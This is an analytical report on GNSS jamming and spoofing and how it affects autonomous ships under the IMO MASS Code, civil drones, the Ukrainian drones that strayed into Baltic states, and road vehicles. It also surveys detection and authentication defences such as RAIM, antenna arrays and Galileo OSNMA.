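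Specialists have not yet examined the Code's navigation rules in detail. The committee wants six of its sub-committees, including the one for navigation and communications, to help revise the text, but it did not have time in May to write specific requests. The navigation sub-committee noted the call for expert input when it met in June, according to InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Navigation Communications and Search and Rescue* (2026).

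### No mention of satellite navigation

The Code and its annexes run to 87 pages and never mention GNSS, GPS, satellites, jamming or spoofing. The word "interference" appears once, in a section on access control that asks for means to detect "cyber intrusion or interference". A flag state (the country where a ship is registered) could read this to include spoofing, but the surrounding text is about keeping unauthorised people out of the ship and its systems, and spoofing does not require access to either.

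Satellite receivers come into the Code only indirectly, because a MASS must also meet the navigation rules that SOLAS sets for all ships.

The same committee session did address false ship tracking by adopting rules, which should take effect on 1 January 2028, for VDES, a more advanced version of AIS. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* explains that VDES adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. Authentication can show who sent a message, which should help against fabricated tracks like those of the British and Dutch warships in 2021. But a ship with a spoofed receiver would still broadcast a false position in an authenticated message, because authentication does not verify the position itself.

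The Code's general provisions can still cover interference without naming it. The most important is the operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do and under what conditions, including where it may sail. Each automated system has its own operational design domain, the conditions in which it works as intended. If a system leaves its domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state under the Code and can continue its voyage. If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it must enter a fallback state defined in advance by its designers.

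Jamming fits this scheme well. A ship that loses GNSS but can find its position by radar is in a degraded state and can carry on. If it has no other way of finding its position, it stops or anchors. Both responses depend on detecting that the GNSS position has been lost.

### A spoofed ship with a working radio link

Suppose software is steering a cargo ship with nobody aboard along a coastal route, supervised by an operator in a remote operations centre. The ship enters a spoofed area, where its reported position moves slowly away from the true one until the two are 600 metres apart. The receiver shows a normal fix, and the radio link works perfectly. The software keeps the reported position on the planned route, which takes the ship 600 metres closer to the shore than planned.

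Ten provisions of the Code bear on this case:

| Provision | What it demands | What the flag state and designer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (chapter 7) | Measures against foreseeable events that affect several systems at once | Whether interference on this route is foreseeable, and how much protection is enough |
| Operational envelope (chapter 8) | Stated limits on area and conditions | Whether trustworthy GNSS is one of the conditions |
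| Design domain (chapter 8) | Each system can detect whether it is within its domain | Whether a false position puts the system outside it |
| Data quality (chapter 9) | Data systems that ensure accuracy and integrity | The largest acceptable error, and how to check it |
| Situational awareness (chapter 16) | Continuous monitoring and analysis of everything necessary for safe navigation | Which sensors to use, and whether to compare them |
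| Route monitoring (chapter 16) | The ship stays within set distances of its route | The distances, and how to confirm the position |
| Alternative means (chapter 16) | The ship can operate safely if its navigation system fails | What counts as a failure, and whether the alternative may use GNSS |
| Override (chapter 16) | A simple, immediate and independent way to take control | How the operator then finds the ship's true position |
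| Connectivity (chapter 17) | A reliable link that carries data intact from authenticated sources | Whether the data were true before the ship sent them |
| Remote control station (chapter 18) | Sufficient and accurate data for the operator | Whether the operator gets radar, depth or video to check the position |

A ship can comply fully with chapter 17 while its satellite position is being spoofed. The chapter requires action, including a fallback state if necessary, when the link to the operator degrades. In this case the link has not degraded and delivers the false position promptly, unaltered and from an authenticated source, so the operator's screen shows the ship where it should be.

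Whether the navigation system has failed depends on the function its designers specified. The Code defines failure as "the loss of the ability of an item to perform the specified function", which can happen without an alarm. If the approved documents require the system to determine the ship's true position to within 50 metres, it has failed once the error exceeds 50 metres. If they require only that it steer by a valid GNSS fix, it has not failed, because the receiver still reports the fix as valid.

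The effect of the rule on design domains depends on the same choice. The rule requires a system to be able to detect whether it is within its domain. If the domain requires a true position, the system must be able to detect spoofing, which is probably the strongest such duty in the Code. If the domain requires only a valid fix, a system with a spoofed position can find that the condition is met and continue towards the shore. Two flag states could approve these two designs and issue the same certificate for both.

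The natural reading is that a navigation system with a 600-metre error has failed, even if it processed a counterfeit signal correctly, because its purpose is to give the ship's true position. The requirement to give remote operators accurate data supports this reading, since data that are 600 metres wrong are inaccurate whether or not an alarm has sounded. But this reading mainly helps accident investigators, and it doesn't help the ship during the voyage unless the designers have also built in a way to detect the error.

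The Code's term "unsafe state" describes the spoofed ship better than "failure" does, at least if the ship's envelope assumes a true position. The term includes a state in which a system operates outside its envelope because of degraded performance and has not entered a fallback state. However, the Code uses the term in only two requirements, both about failures of the remote operations centre or its control stations. No provision requires a ship to avoid an unsafe state that begins with its own navigation.

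### If the ship does notice

The Code is much more useful once the software raises an alarm, for example because the echo sounder shows 15 metres of water where the chart shows 40. The master, who may be ashore, must receive the alert. The operator must be able to override the software at once, and must have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking responsibility.

"Enough time" may be hard to provide. At 12 knots the ship covers 370 metres a minute, and the operator may first need several minutes to work out the true position from radar. Taking control of the rudder doesn't help an operator who doesn't know where the deep water is. The Code requires the override to be independent of the systems it controls, but sets no such requirement for the position shown on the operator's screen.

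A ship whose fallback state is to stop and hold position will follow a false signal if its thrusters hold position by GNSS. Anchoring does not need satellites, and the Code requires anchoring equipment that works remotely or automatically in a fallback state, but an anchor is useful only in fairly shallow water with a suitable seabed. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available. A flag state could reasonably interpret "independent" to mean that at least one of them works without GNSS, but the Code does not state this explicitly.

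The same centre may be supervising other ships in the area. Under the Code, an abnormal situation that affects several ships should count as an alarm, which ranks just below an emergency alarm. Staffing levels should allow for fallback states and emergencies, but the flag state decides how many operators are enough. These provisions at least reflect the problem that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco.

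A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) must keep enough data to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions, for at least 30 days. After an incident, investigators should therefore have more evidence than the AIS tracks that dominate public accounts of the *MSC Antonia* grounding. But 30 days is short if the crew ashore never realise that anything went wrong.

### Goals or tests

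The Code leaves so much open by design. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* explains that a goal-based framework defines requirements and expected performance. It does not prescribe equipment. The IMO describes the last part of the Code, which includes the chapters on navigation and connectivity, as goal-based and the earlier parts as prescriptive. But the earlier parts mostly prescribe procedures, such as which documents to submit, and they set no limit on position error either.

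There are good reasons to impose a general duty to prepare for foreseeable events rather than a specific test. A coastal vessel that can match its surroundings to a map needs different protection from a bulk carrier in mid-ocean. Technology also changes faster than treaties. The voluntary Code took nearly a decade of discussion, and a test written into the mandatory version would have to suit ships built well after 2032. Designers might also build systems that pass the test but cope badly with anything else. A general duty would not become outdated in this way, and it already covers any form of interference in the Gulf or the eastern Baltic.

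The weakness is that each flag state judges for itself whether a design meets the goal. Shipowners can choose where to register, so a strict flag state may lose business to a lenient one. Some flag states may also lack the experts to challenge a designer's risk assessment. At the May session, delegations pointed out that many developing countries have limited technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships.

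The Code's benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but conventional ships also accept false positions, often without a warning. A designer could argue that an autonomous ship with the same receiver is no worse. A flag state could answer that a conventional ship has an officer who can look out of the window, and that the design must replace that officer's checks. The second argument is better, but nobody has measured how often officers catch a small position error, so neither side could say what performance would count as equal.

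An explicit test would give them something to measure. A ship could be fed false positions that gradually drift away from its true position, and pass if it raises an alarm before the error exceeds its safe distance from the nearest danger. The approval process already requires a test plan that considers "incorrect and unexpected inputs", and a false position is an incorrect input. However, the Code does not explicitly require the plan to include false positions, or specify how soon the ship must respond.

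A full-scale spoofing test would be awkward to run because broadcasting counterfeit signals at sea would itself be interference and could mislead other ships. Testers would need either official permission or a way to keep the signals inside the equipment. The Code allows simulation as part of the testing but not as a replacement for full-scale tests. A sensible compromise would be to feed false positions into the navigation system during sea trials, with a crew aboard who know the true position. This would test how the software responds, but not how the receiver does.

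The two approaches are compatible. The mandatory Code could keep its general goals and add one minimum test for position. The pass mark could be set in a separate guideline, which the IMO can update more easily than a treaty. It could be less strict for ships that never sail near a coast or in busy waters.

Evidence for setting that limit could come from the experience-building phase. The working group due to meet in December is to design a reporting template and choose its data fields. If one field covered interference, the drafters would have some real cases to work from in 2028. Russia has already given the IMO a paper on its experience with autonomous ships, and the records from its two ferries are probably among the most useful. To share them, Russia would have to document the effects of interference that it attributes to its own defence.

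## Civil drones and self-driving vehicles

A ship that cannot trust its position can often stop while someone works out where it is. A small drone has much less time, because a typical camera drone flies for only about half an hour on one battery. Most models also have no second way to find their position. Road vehicles are usually better off because they have other sensors and can stop, but a few depend on satellite navigation as heavily as drones do.

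### What a drone does with its position

A quadcopter can stay level without GNSS by using gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure its tilt. A barometer gives its approximate height. These sensors are poor at detecting sideways movement over the ground, so to hold position in wind, the flight controller compares the drone's GNSS position with its target position and tilts the drone until the two match.

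Several other drone functions use the same position. Return-to-home stores the take-off point so that the drone can fly back there by itself. Geofences and Remote ID broadcasts also rely on the position, and traffic management services use the broadcasts to keep drones apart. Airliners use ADS-B to stay apart, but Sharifi and colleagues note that regulators discourage or forbid it on small drones because so many of them would crowd the frequency.

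| Function | With no position | With a false position |
|---|---|---|
| Holding position | The drone drifts with the wind | The drone moves to cancel a drift that isn't happening |
| Return-to-home | The drone does not know which way home is | It flies to the wrong place |
| Geofence | The software cannot tell which side of the boundary the drone is on | The drone crosses a real boundary, or reacts to one that is far away |
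| Remote ID | The broadcast lacks a valid location | The broadcast gives the wrong location |
| Traffic management | The service loses track of the drone | The service separates drones according to places where they are not |

Geofencing may also explain why so many spoofed ships and aircraft appear at airports. Consumer drones used to land, or refuse to take off, inside no-fly zones that their manufacturers had stored around airports, so a false position at an airport could ground them. C4ADS and others have suggested this as a reason spoofers choose airport positions. That choice would make little sense against military drones, which have no such limits. It should also be less effective against newer consumer models, because DJI, the largest manufacturer, has replaced most of its hard limits with warnings in Europe and the United States.

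### Why hovering, landing and returning can all fail

A drone that loses its control link will hover, land or fly home, depending on how its autopilot is set up. These responses work well while GNSS is available, but much less well when it has failed.

Hovering gives the pilot time to take over. But a drone that cannot measure its drift moves with the air, and a light wind of 5 metres per second can carry it 300 metres in a minute. Some models can hold position with a downward-facing camera if they are low enough and the light is good. Fixed-wing drones, like those Zipline uses to deliver blood in Rwanda and Ghana, cannot hover, and although they can circle instead, they also drift with the wind as they do so.

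Landing at once limits how far the drone can stray, but it may come down on a lake or a motorway. It also drifts as it descends. From a height of 100 metres, a descent at 3 metres per second takes 33 seconds, during which the same light wind moves the drone about 170 metres.

Returning home is the worst choice for a drone without GNSS, because it needs its position to find the way. Some drones could use a compass to fly roughly towards home, but they could not detect when they had arrived.

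A false position may trigger none of these responses. The autopilot starts them when the receiver reports no fix, the link drops or the battery runs low, and a spoofed receiver reports a normal fix. If the reported position is 2 km east of the real one, the drone may fly without any alarm until its battery runs low and it turns for home. It then steers until the reported position matches the take-off point, and lands 2 km west of it. A pilot who can see the drone will notice it going the wrong way and can fly it back by hand, but a pilot who has only a map on a screen will see the drone shown as arriving home.

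### What European and US rules require

Everyday drone flights in the European Union fall into the "open" category, which covers drones under 25 kg. The pilot must normally keep the drone in sight and below 120 metres. The EU's product standards, set out in Delegated Regulation 2019/945, require most ready-made drones above the lightest class to have a geo-awareness function that alerts the pilot to airspace limits and warns when the drone's positioning is too poor for the function to work. If the control link fails, the drone must have a predictable way to recover it or end the flight safely. The regulation has no matching requirement for a lost position, so the pilot has to handle that failure.

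Riskier flights, including most of those beyond the pilot's sight, need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Under the standard method, SORA, operators must show that no probable failure would take the drone outside the airspace approved for the flight. This includes failures of outside systems, and the guidance gives GNSS as an example. A failure is "probable" if it is likely to happen at least once in the system's life. Loss of GNSS easily meets that definition near the eastern Gulf of Finland, so an operator there should need a way to keep the drone inside its approved airspace without GNSS. It is less clear whether a false position counts as a GNSS failure, but it can take a drone out of that airspace just as easily.

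In the United States, the ordinary rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) require no particular navigation equipment. The pilot must keep the drone in sight and ensure that it will not create an undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. Under the separate Remote ID rule, the position a drone broadcasts must be within 100 feet (30 metres) of its true position 95% of the time. If the drone stops broadcasting the required information, the pilot must land as soon as practicable.

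A drone that loses its position to jamming cannot broadcast it, so the pilot may be legally required to land. A spoofed drone keeps broadcasting as usual, so the pilot gets no warning that the reported position no longer meets the accuracy requirement. Both sets of rules handle the problem tolerably well while the pilot can see the drone. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, much depends on the conditions the authority attaches to its approval.

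### Civil drones lost so far

Two drone losses are fairly well documented, though neither happened in the regions where interference is now worst. In May 2012, a Camcopter S-100, an uncrewed helicopter made by Austria's Schiebel, crashed into its own control van in Incheon, South Korea, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. North Korea was jamming GPS in the area, and the operators had lost the signal before the crash, but other factors may have contributed. In October 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour, and the city's tourism board blamed GPS jamming. There was no war nearby, but the case shows that one disturbance can bring down many drones at once.

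No public count of civil drones lost to interference around the Baltic, the Black Sea or the Gulf is known. Reporting rules are probably part of the reason. A US drone pilot flying under the ordinary rules has to report an accident only if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, so the loss of a drone that drifts into a lake goes unrecorded.

Suspended services are an equally poor guide to the effects of interference, because governments often ground drones for security reasons. Poland banned civil drones along its eastern border for three months from September 2025, after Russian drones had entered the country. The ban would have stopped a drone delivery service even if its satellite navigation receivers were working.

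Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, reports in its notice *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* that satellite navigation reception at ground level is normal except very close to the eastern border and on the coast of the eastern Gulf of Finland. Elsewhere, terrain, vegetation and buildings weaken the interference. The agency warns that drones may still have trouble. This is consistent with their height, since the horizon hides far fewer sources of interference from a drone in the air than from a car.

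A drone controlled over the mobile network might at least keep its control link during interference. Traficom says that interference has not affected Finland's mobile networks, which have their own secured time source. The National Land Survey of Finland includes telecommunications among the services that interference disrupts, but Traficom's account is more specific and probably more reliable. The Land Survey also says there are currently few ways to stop or prevent the interference.

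### The Ukrainian drones that came down in NATO countries

Interference can also endanger people who are not using GNSS. In March 2026, Ukraine stepped up its long-range drone attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Some of the drones ended up in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania instead, and more followed during later attacks. The interference affected the drones it was meant to stop, but they then carried their explosives into countries that were not at war.

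Finland has published the best evidence on the cause. Its police and border guard investigated four drones that came down in the southeast of the country in March and April. Lehto (2026), in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, reported their September conclusion that Ukraine had not aimed the drones at Finland. They found that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course. All four carried explosives but caused no injuries or property damage.

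The Finnish investigators worked with the Ukrainian authorities and reconstructed the drones' routes over the gulf, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). They could not tell exactly where in Ukraine the flights had begun. One drone exploded when it hit trees, and the authorities destroyed the other three in controlled explosions.

The reference to the weather suggests how the drones went astray. A drone without GNSS may still be able to measure its heading and its speed through the air, but not how far the wind is pushing it. A steady crosswind of 10 metres per second would move it 36 km sideways in an hour. Jamming cannot send a drone to a chosen place, so if the Finnish conclusion is right, nobody chose where these four came down.

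Finnish officials had suspected jamming from the start. In late March, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said that Russia's jamming "could explain" the drift, according to The Star's *Finland reports territorial violation by drones, at least one from Ukraine* (2026). UNN's *Finnish intelligence service reports Russian fakes after drone incidents* reported that the security service, Supo, also linked the incidents to Russian jamming. The suspicion held up, but the air force had wrongly identified one drone as an AN-196, a large long-range model. The investigators found that all four were Vendettas, fixed-wing drones about two metres across.

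### Straying or steered

There is much less evidence from the other countries. On 25 March a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. A defence ministry official, Liisa Tagel, said that drones had "either strayed off course or were diverted" and that Russia used both jamming and spoofing. Her statement is more cautious than the title of the RBC-Ukraine article that quotes her, *Estonia names those responsible for drone*. In October, Estonian prosecutors closed their investigation without establishing where the drone had come from, because the explosion had left too little of it. They found no grounds to think it was a deliberate attack on Estonia, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026).

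The Latvian general Ēģils Leščinskis likewise left open whether the drones in March had gone off course by themselves or because of electronic warfare, according to Meduza's *Last week Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania* (2026). In August, however, the Latvian armed forces said that Russian electronic warfare had brought in a drone that NATO jets shot down near Balvi, Карп’як reports in *Винищувачі НАТО збили безпілотник над Латвією*.

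Ukraine has made the strongest accusation. On 7 May two of its drones entered Latvia from Russia, and a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border, was hit. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said that Russia was "deliberately diverting" them from their targets. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) calls this the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia uses such a tactic. But it is an allegation by a government whose drones had just damaged a friendly country, and the quoted statement includes no supporting measurements.

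| Incident in 2026 | Official explanation | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Finland, March and April | Jamming and weather (Finnish police and border guard) | Jamming detected at the time, routes over the gulf, recovered drones |
| Auvere, Estonia, 25 March | Strayed or diverted (Estonian defence ministry) | No origin or cause established |
| Rēzekne, Latvia, 7 May | Deliberately diverted (Ukrainian foreign minister) | Statement |
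| Balvi, Latvia, August | Russian electronic warfare (Latvian armed forces) | Statement |
| Pasvalys, Lithuania, 18 October | Possibly redirected (Ukrainian foreign ministry) | Statement, with an offer to share information |
| Lithuania, 11 November | Possibly disrupted (Lithuanian military official) | Statement |

*Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, says that claims of systematic takeover are probably exaggerated and that navigation errors caused by interference are more plausible in most cases. It notes that relatively few of the hundreds of long-range drones Ukraine has sent towards northwestern Russia have strayed. This fits the Finnish finding, but Russia could still have steered some of the drones that strayed. To show that, investigators would need evidence of spoofing, such as a recovered flight log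 that differs from the drone's radar track.

### What the stray drones have done

The drones have caused little physical damage so far. They damaged four empty oil tanks in Rēzekne. A drone that crashed in Lithuania's Pasvalys district on 18 October damaged a moving car but did not hurt the person inside, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). Luck has played a large part in this, since a warhead of a few kilograms could kill everyone in a car.

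The disruption has been much wider than the damage. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a warning on 15 May led Finland to reroute air traffic at Helsinki and shipping in the Gulf of Finland. Five days later, Lithuania suspended flights at Vilnius airport and stopped trains around the capital. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the Rēzekne strike. On the night of 10–11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and one alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

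Shooting the drones down is also risky. One of the November drones flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly crossed into Poland, returned to Lithuania and went on to Latvia. NATO jets found it near Kaunas but did not fire because it was over an urban area. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed, and searchers found the remains of one missile in the Biržai district, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). The wandering route is consistent with the drone having lost track of its position, but the Lithuanian military has not established that it did.

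### Which road vehicles depend on GNSS most

On the road, people often talk about "cars that use GPS" as if they were all alike. The systems in the table run from the most dependent to the least:

| System | What it needs from GNSS | Other references | Evidence of what happens when GNSS fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-steering farm machinery | Position to a few centimetres, all the time | The driver, if there is one | Field, but from a solar storm |
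| Messages between vehicles | The position in every message | Few in current equipment | Tests |
| Navigation and dispatch apps | The right street | The driver, phone networks | Field, from Israel |
| Driver assistance | The right road, for some functions | Cameras, radar, the driver | One company's test, and inference |
| Self-driving cars with detailed maps | A rough starting position | Lidar, cameras, stored map | Operators' accounts |

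This order does not rank the systems by danger, since a tractor that drifts off course in an empty field is less of a threat than a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway.

Many modern tractors steer themselves along parallel lines, using corrections from a fixed reference receiver to reduce GNSS errors to a few centimetres. A bare field has no lane markings or buildings to steer by instead. If jamming stops the guidance, the driver can take the wheel, but the work becomes slower and less exact, and it may have to stop at night. A solar storm caused the same problem on 10 May 2024, when it degraded satellite guidance in the middle of planting and some farmers in the American Midwest stopped work.

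A false position could do more damage to the crop, because the tractor would keep working. Farmers often plant maize in rows 75 cm apart, so a mechanical weeder that is 35 cm off its line will cut into the plants. A driver would probably notice within a few metres, but a driverless tractor might finish the field. It might not stop at the edge either if its geofence relies on the same receiver. Obstacle-detection cameras would help it avoid people and fences, but wouldn't necessarily help it follow the rows. These are inferences from how the machines work, not reports of accidents.

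### False positions in messages between vehicles

Some vehicles broadcast short messages with their position, speed and direction, so that other vehicles can warn their drivers about a car they cannot yet see. The position is most of what the message contains, and the receiving vehicle may be unable to check it, because the messages are meant to cover places that its own sensors cannot reach.

Jiménez and colleagues tested undetected spoofing in which false positions made a vehicle appear to travel at a steady 90, 145 or 200 km/h, and this degraded the service. The researchers warn that spoofing could cause false collision alerts and manipulate traffic flows, but neither is known to have been recorded on a public road. Most earlier research on the security of these messages assumed that the positions were correct or only simulated the effects of false ones.

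Digital signatures do not solve this for cars or ships, because a unit signs its position whether or not it is correct. The risk to other road users depends on how their vehicles respond to the message. A car that brakes automatically because of a message alone could cause a rear-end collision. If the car only alerts the driver, or waits for its own radar to confirm the danger, a false message is mostly a nuisance. Few cars exchange such messages today, so the immediate risk is small, but manufacturers should decide how cars will respond before many more do.

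### Drivers and couriers in Israel and the Gulf

Navigation apps provide the clearest field evidence from the roads. In early April 2024, when Israel expected an attack from Iran, apps such as Waze showed drivers in Tel Aviv as being at Beirut's airport. The Israeli military acknowledged disrupting GPS and called it a necessary defence. The disruption also created an arguably greater danger than wrong turns, because a rocket-warning app that placed users in Lebanon could not give them the right warning. The military therefore told people to enter their location in the app by hand.

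Drivers who know the city can follow road signs when their navigation app shows them in another country. Couriers and taxi drivers have a harder time because they get work through apps that assign each order to somebody nearby. A courier in Tel Aviv whose app shows a position in Beirut may get no orders. Customers will also have trouble because their phones show the same wrong location.

Gulf cities have probably seen much the same. Humphreys's remark about delivery drivers there, published by the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, is an expert's opinion about what Gulf states would accept, not a measurement of delays. Nobody seems to have published how many deliveries were late or lost in either region.

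### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Lane keeping and distance control in assisted cars use cameras and radar, so they should keep working during jamming. GNSS matters for functions that rely on a map. Since July 2024, every new car in the European Union has had to warn a driver who exceeds the speed limit, and many get the limit from a map as well as from cameras. A false position might make the software apply the limit of a neighbouring street. Some hands-free driving systems work only on mapped motorways and could switch off if they could no longer identify the road.

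In 2019 the Israeli company Regulus Cyber spoofed the satellite navigation of a Tesla Model 3 that was following a motorway route with driver assistance. It reported that the car slowed down and left the motorway at the wrong place. Regulus sells protection against spoofing, and Tesla dismissed its claims as marketing. Even by the company's account, the false position affected the car's route but not its ability to follow the lane, as one would expect if lane-keeping relies on other sensors.

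A false position could also delay help after a crash. New car models in the European Union have had to carry eCall, an automatic emergency call system, since 2018. It sends the car's GNSS position to the emergency services and opens a voice line. The data include a flag that shows whether the position is very likely within 150 metres of the true one. A jammed receiver should clear that flag, but a spoofed one may leave it set, and an unconscious driver could not tell the operator the right location.

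Robotaxis that match lidar or camera data to a detailed map depend least on GNSS, but the field evidence for this is thin. The most specific public evidence from the Gulf is Autogo's own account and one reporter's ride. WeRide and Apollo Go are not known to have said how their cars there handled interference. No operator is known to have published how often its cars lost or rejected a satellite position, how many stopped as a result, or how often remote staff had to step in. Regulators could ask for all three figures, since the cars presumably log them.

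A robotaxi may have trouble finding its passenger even when its own position is accurate. Ride apps normally take the pick-up point from the customer's phone, which has no lidar or detailed map to check a false position against. In the Gulf, false phone positions could affect ordinary service more often than errors in the car's own navigation. A human driver can phone the passenger and ask which entrance they are at. Robotaxi operators could get most of the same benefit by having passengers type an address or choose a marked pick-up point.

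## Detecting false signals and navigating without satellites

A vehicle that meets interference must detect that its position may be wrong, reject the false signals, continue without GNSS if necessary, and recover once the genuine signals return. Few defences do more than one or two of these. Detecting interference is of limited use to a drone that has no other way to find its position. A ship may carry a backup system, but it won't help if nobody realises that the GNSS position is false.

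IALA considers misleading position information generally more harmful than none. A defence that only turns spoofing into an obvious loss of position is therefore useful, though the vehicle then needs another way to navigate.

### Noticing interference

The simplest checks for false signals use measurements the receiver already makes, and many civilian receivers have some version of them. Genuine signals arrive at a low and fairly steady strength, so a sudden change suggests that another transmitter is nearby. Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026) warn in *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* that neither these simple checks nor more elaborate methods can always distinguish subtle spoofing from genuine signals.

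A receiver can also check whether its satellite measurements are consistent with one another. It needs four satellites to calculate a position, so a fifth provides a spare measurement. If the five distances do not fit a single point, at least one is wrong, and with a sixth satellite the receiver can work out which one to discard. Aircraft have used this check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), for decades. Engineers designed it to detect faulty satellites, such as the GPS satellite whose clock drifted in January 2004 until distances measured from it were wrong by 285 km. RAIM is much less effective against spoofing, because counterfeit signals may be consistent with one another, and it cannot restore a position lost to jamming.

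The direction of a signal is harder to imitate. Genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky, while false signals from a single ground transmitter all come from one place. A receiver with two antennas can sometimes detect the difference by comparing their signals. An array of several antennas can measure the direction itself and is also sensitive to faint interference. *Final Report*, a document in the digital library of Germany's maritime and hydrographic agency, describes an array that registered interference on 13 June 2022 while the receiver's signal quality, satellite count and position all stayed normal. An array can therefore give early warning, but some of its alarms will be for harmless interference.

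Airliners, ships and robotaxis already compare GNSS with other sensors to some extent, which catches errors that no check inside the receiver can catch. The comparison works only if GNSS has not been correcting those sensors.

### A detector trained on simulated flights

Some researchers have trained neural networks to recognise spoofing. Zelinka and colleagues gave theirs only the measured distances to the satellites, and looked at how the rate of change of each distance varies over time. This reflects the aircraft's acceleration, so a shift in the false position can look like an acceleration that is implausible for an aircraft.

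The researchers wrote a program that simulated aircraft landing at random places around the world and produced more than 67,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing. Half of the attacks moved one aircraft's position smoothly, and half suddenly shifted the positions of every receiver in a region. The false positions were 300 to 1,000 metres from the true ones, and each attack lasted between 100 and 568 seconds.

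The best network misclassified 0.16% of the test data. Its error rate was 0.31% for attacks on one aircraft and 0.03% for regional ones. According to the paper's discussion, regional attacks should be harder to detect, but the results were the opposite. This makes sense because a sudden shift is easier to spot than a gradual one.

The test data resemble real interference only loosely. The same program generated the training and test sequences, so the score measures how well the network learned that program's version of spoofing. Over the Black Sea, the jumps have been far larger and should be easier to detect, but they often follow a period of jamming. The simulation models noise and missing satellites but not jamming. A jammed receiver may produce odd measurements that were absent from the training data, and the network may mistake them for spoofing. The simulated aircraft also never react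 to the false position, although a real autopilot might.

Spoofing was also unusually common in the test, making up 22% of the data. The network wrongly flagged about 0.06% of the clean data and missed 0.5% of the spoofed data, so nearly every alarm was correct. On a route where spoofing occurred only 0.1% of the time, the same error rates would make about four in ten alarms false.

Zelinka and colleagues say that real-world use needs more investigation. Their result shows that the distances contain enough information to reveal the kinds of spoofing they simulated, but not that an airline could rely on the detector, and there is no sign that any airline does.

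### Antennas that ignore a direction

An antenna array can suppress interference as well as detect it. By combining the signals from the array's elements, a receiver can become almost insensitive in the direction of the interference while still receiving satellites elsewhere. This helps against both jamming and spoofing, but the receiver also loses any genuine satellites in that direction. Arrays are also more expensive and larger than ordinary antennas, and most small drones have no room for one.

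Armed forces have used such antennas for decades. Civilian versions are still uncommon, partly because export controls have long restricted them. IALA mentions a much simpler measure, putting a metal plate under an ordinary antenna. The plate blocks reflections and some interference from sources below.

Receivers that use several frequencies can switch to another if interference affects only one. This helps against simple jammers but may not be enough near a war. The Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded jamming in eastern Estonia that affected all three main frequency bands, according to RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026).

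### What Galileo's signature proves

Galileo is so far the only global system with an operational authentication service for civilian users, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). OSNMA protects the navigation message, which contains the satellites' positions and clock errors.

Galan-Figueras and colleagues explain how a receiver checks that a Galileo message is genuine. Along with the message, the satellite broadcasts short tags calculated from it with a secret key, which Galileo publishes only afterwards. The receiver stores the message and tags, then uses the published key to check that they match. A spoofer cannot calculate valid tags in advance without the key, and once the key is public, receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine, by tracing it through a chain of earlier keys to a public key it already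 holds.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that OSNMA authenticates only the contents of the message, not the time the signal took to arrive. It also restricts the service to uses that cannot affect the safety of human life, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement OSNMA. There is no certification scheme for receivers, so a user's protection depends on how well the manufacturer has implemented the checks.

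OSNMA is probably most widely used so far in tachographs, which record the working hours of truck and bus drivers. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph that supports OSNMA. This makes the record of a journey harder to falsify, but the tachograph does not steer the vehicle. Romania also requires authenticated positions on new patrol vessels.

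Authentication does not prevent jamming, which can itself stop authentication from working. In Estonia, the Finnish researchers found that OSNMA failed for some satellites and became less available overall during jamming, although nobody was spoofing. Their receiver kept tracking the satellites, but with weaker signals and a less accurate position. RNTF describes the jamming as strong, but the researchers call the conditions moderate in their abstract. That makes the finding more worrying, because moderate jamming covers a larger area.

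A failed check is therefore not proof of spoofing. A receiver that discards every satellite that fails may throw away good measurements when it has few to spare, but one that keeps using those satellites loses the protection. A well-designed receiver would distinguish a tag it could not read from one it read and found to be wrong. The researchers have released their raw recordings, which should also let developers of learned detectors test for false alarms during real jamming.

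### Authenticating the distance as well

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to protect the signal's arrival time too. The satellite encrypts the ranging code on a separate frequency, so nobody without the secret key can know the code before the satellite transmits it. A receiver cannot recognise the code either, so it records short stretches of signal and checks them later.

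The receiver first downloads encrypted copies of certain pieces of the pattern, each up to 16 milliseconds long. Once OSNMA has published the key, the receiver decrypts the copies and searches its recording for a matching piece. If it finds one, it can determine when that part of the signal arrived and calculate an authenticated distance.

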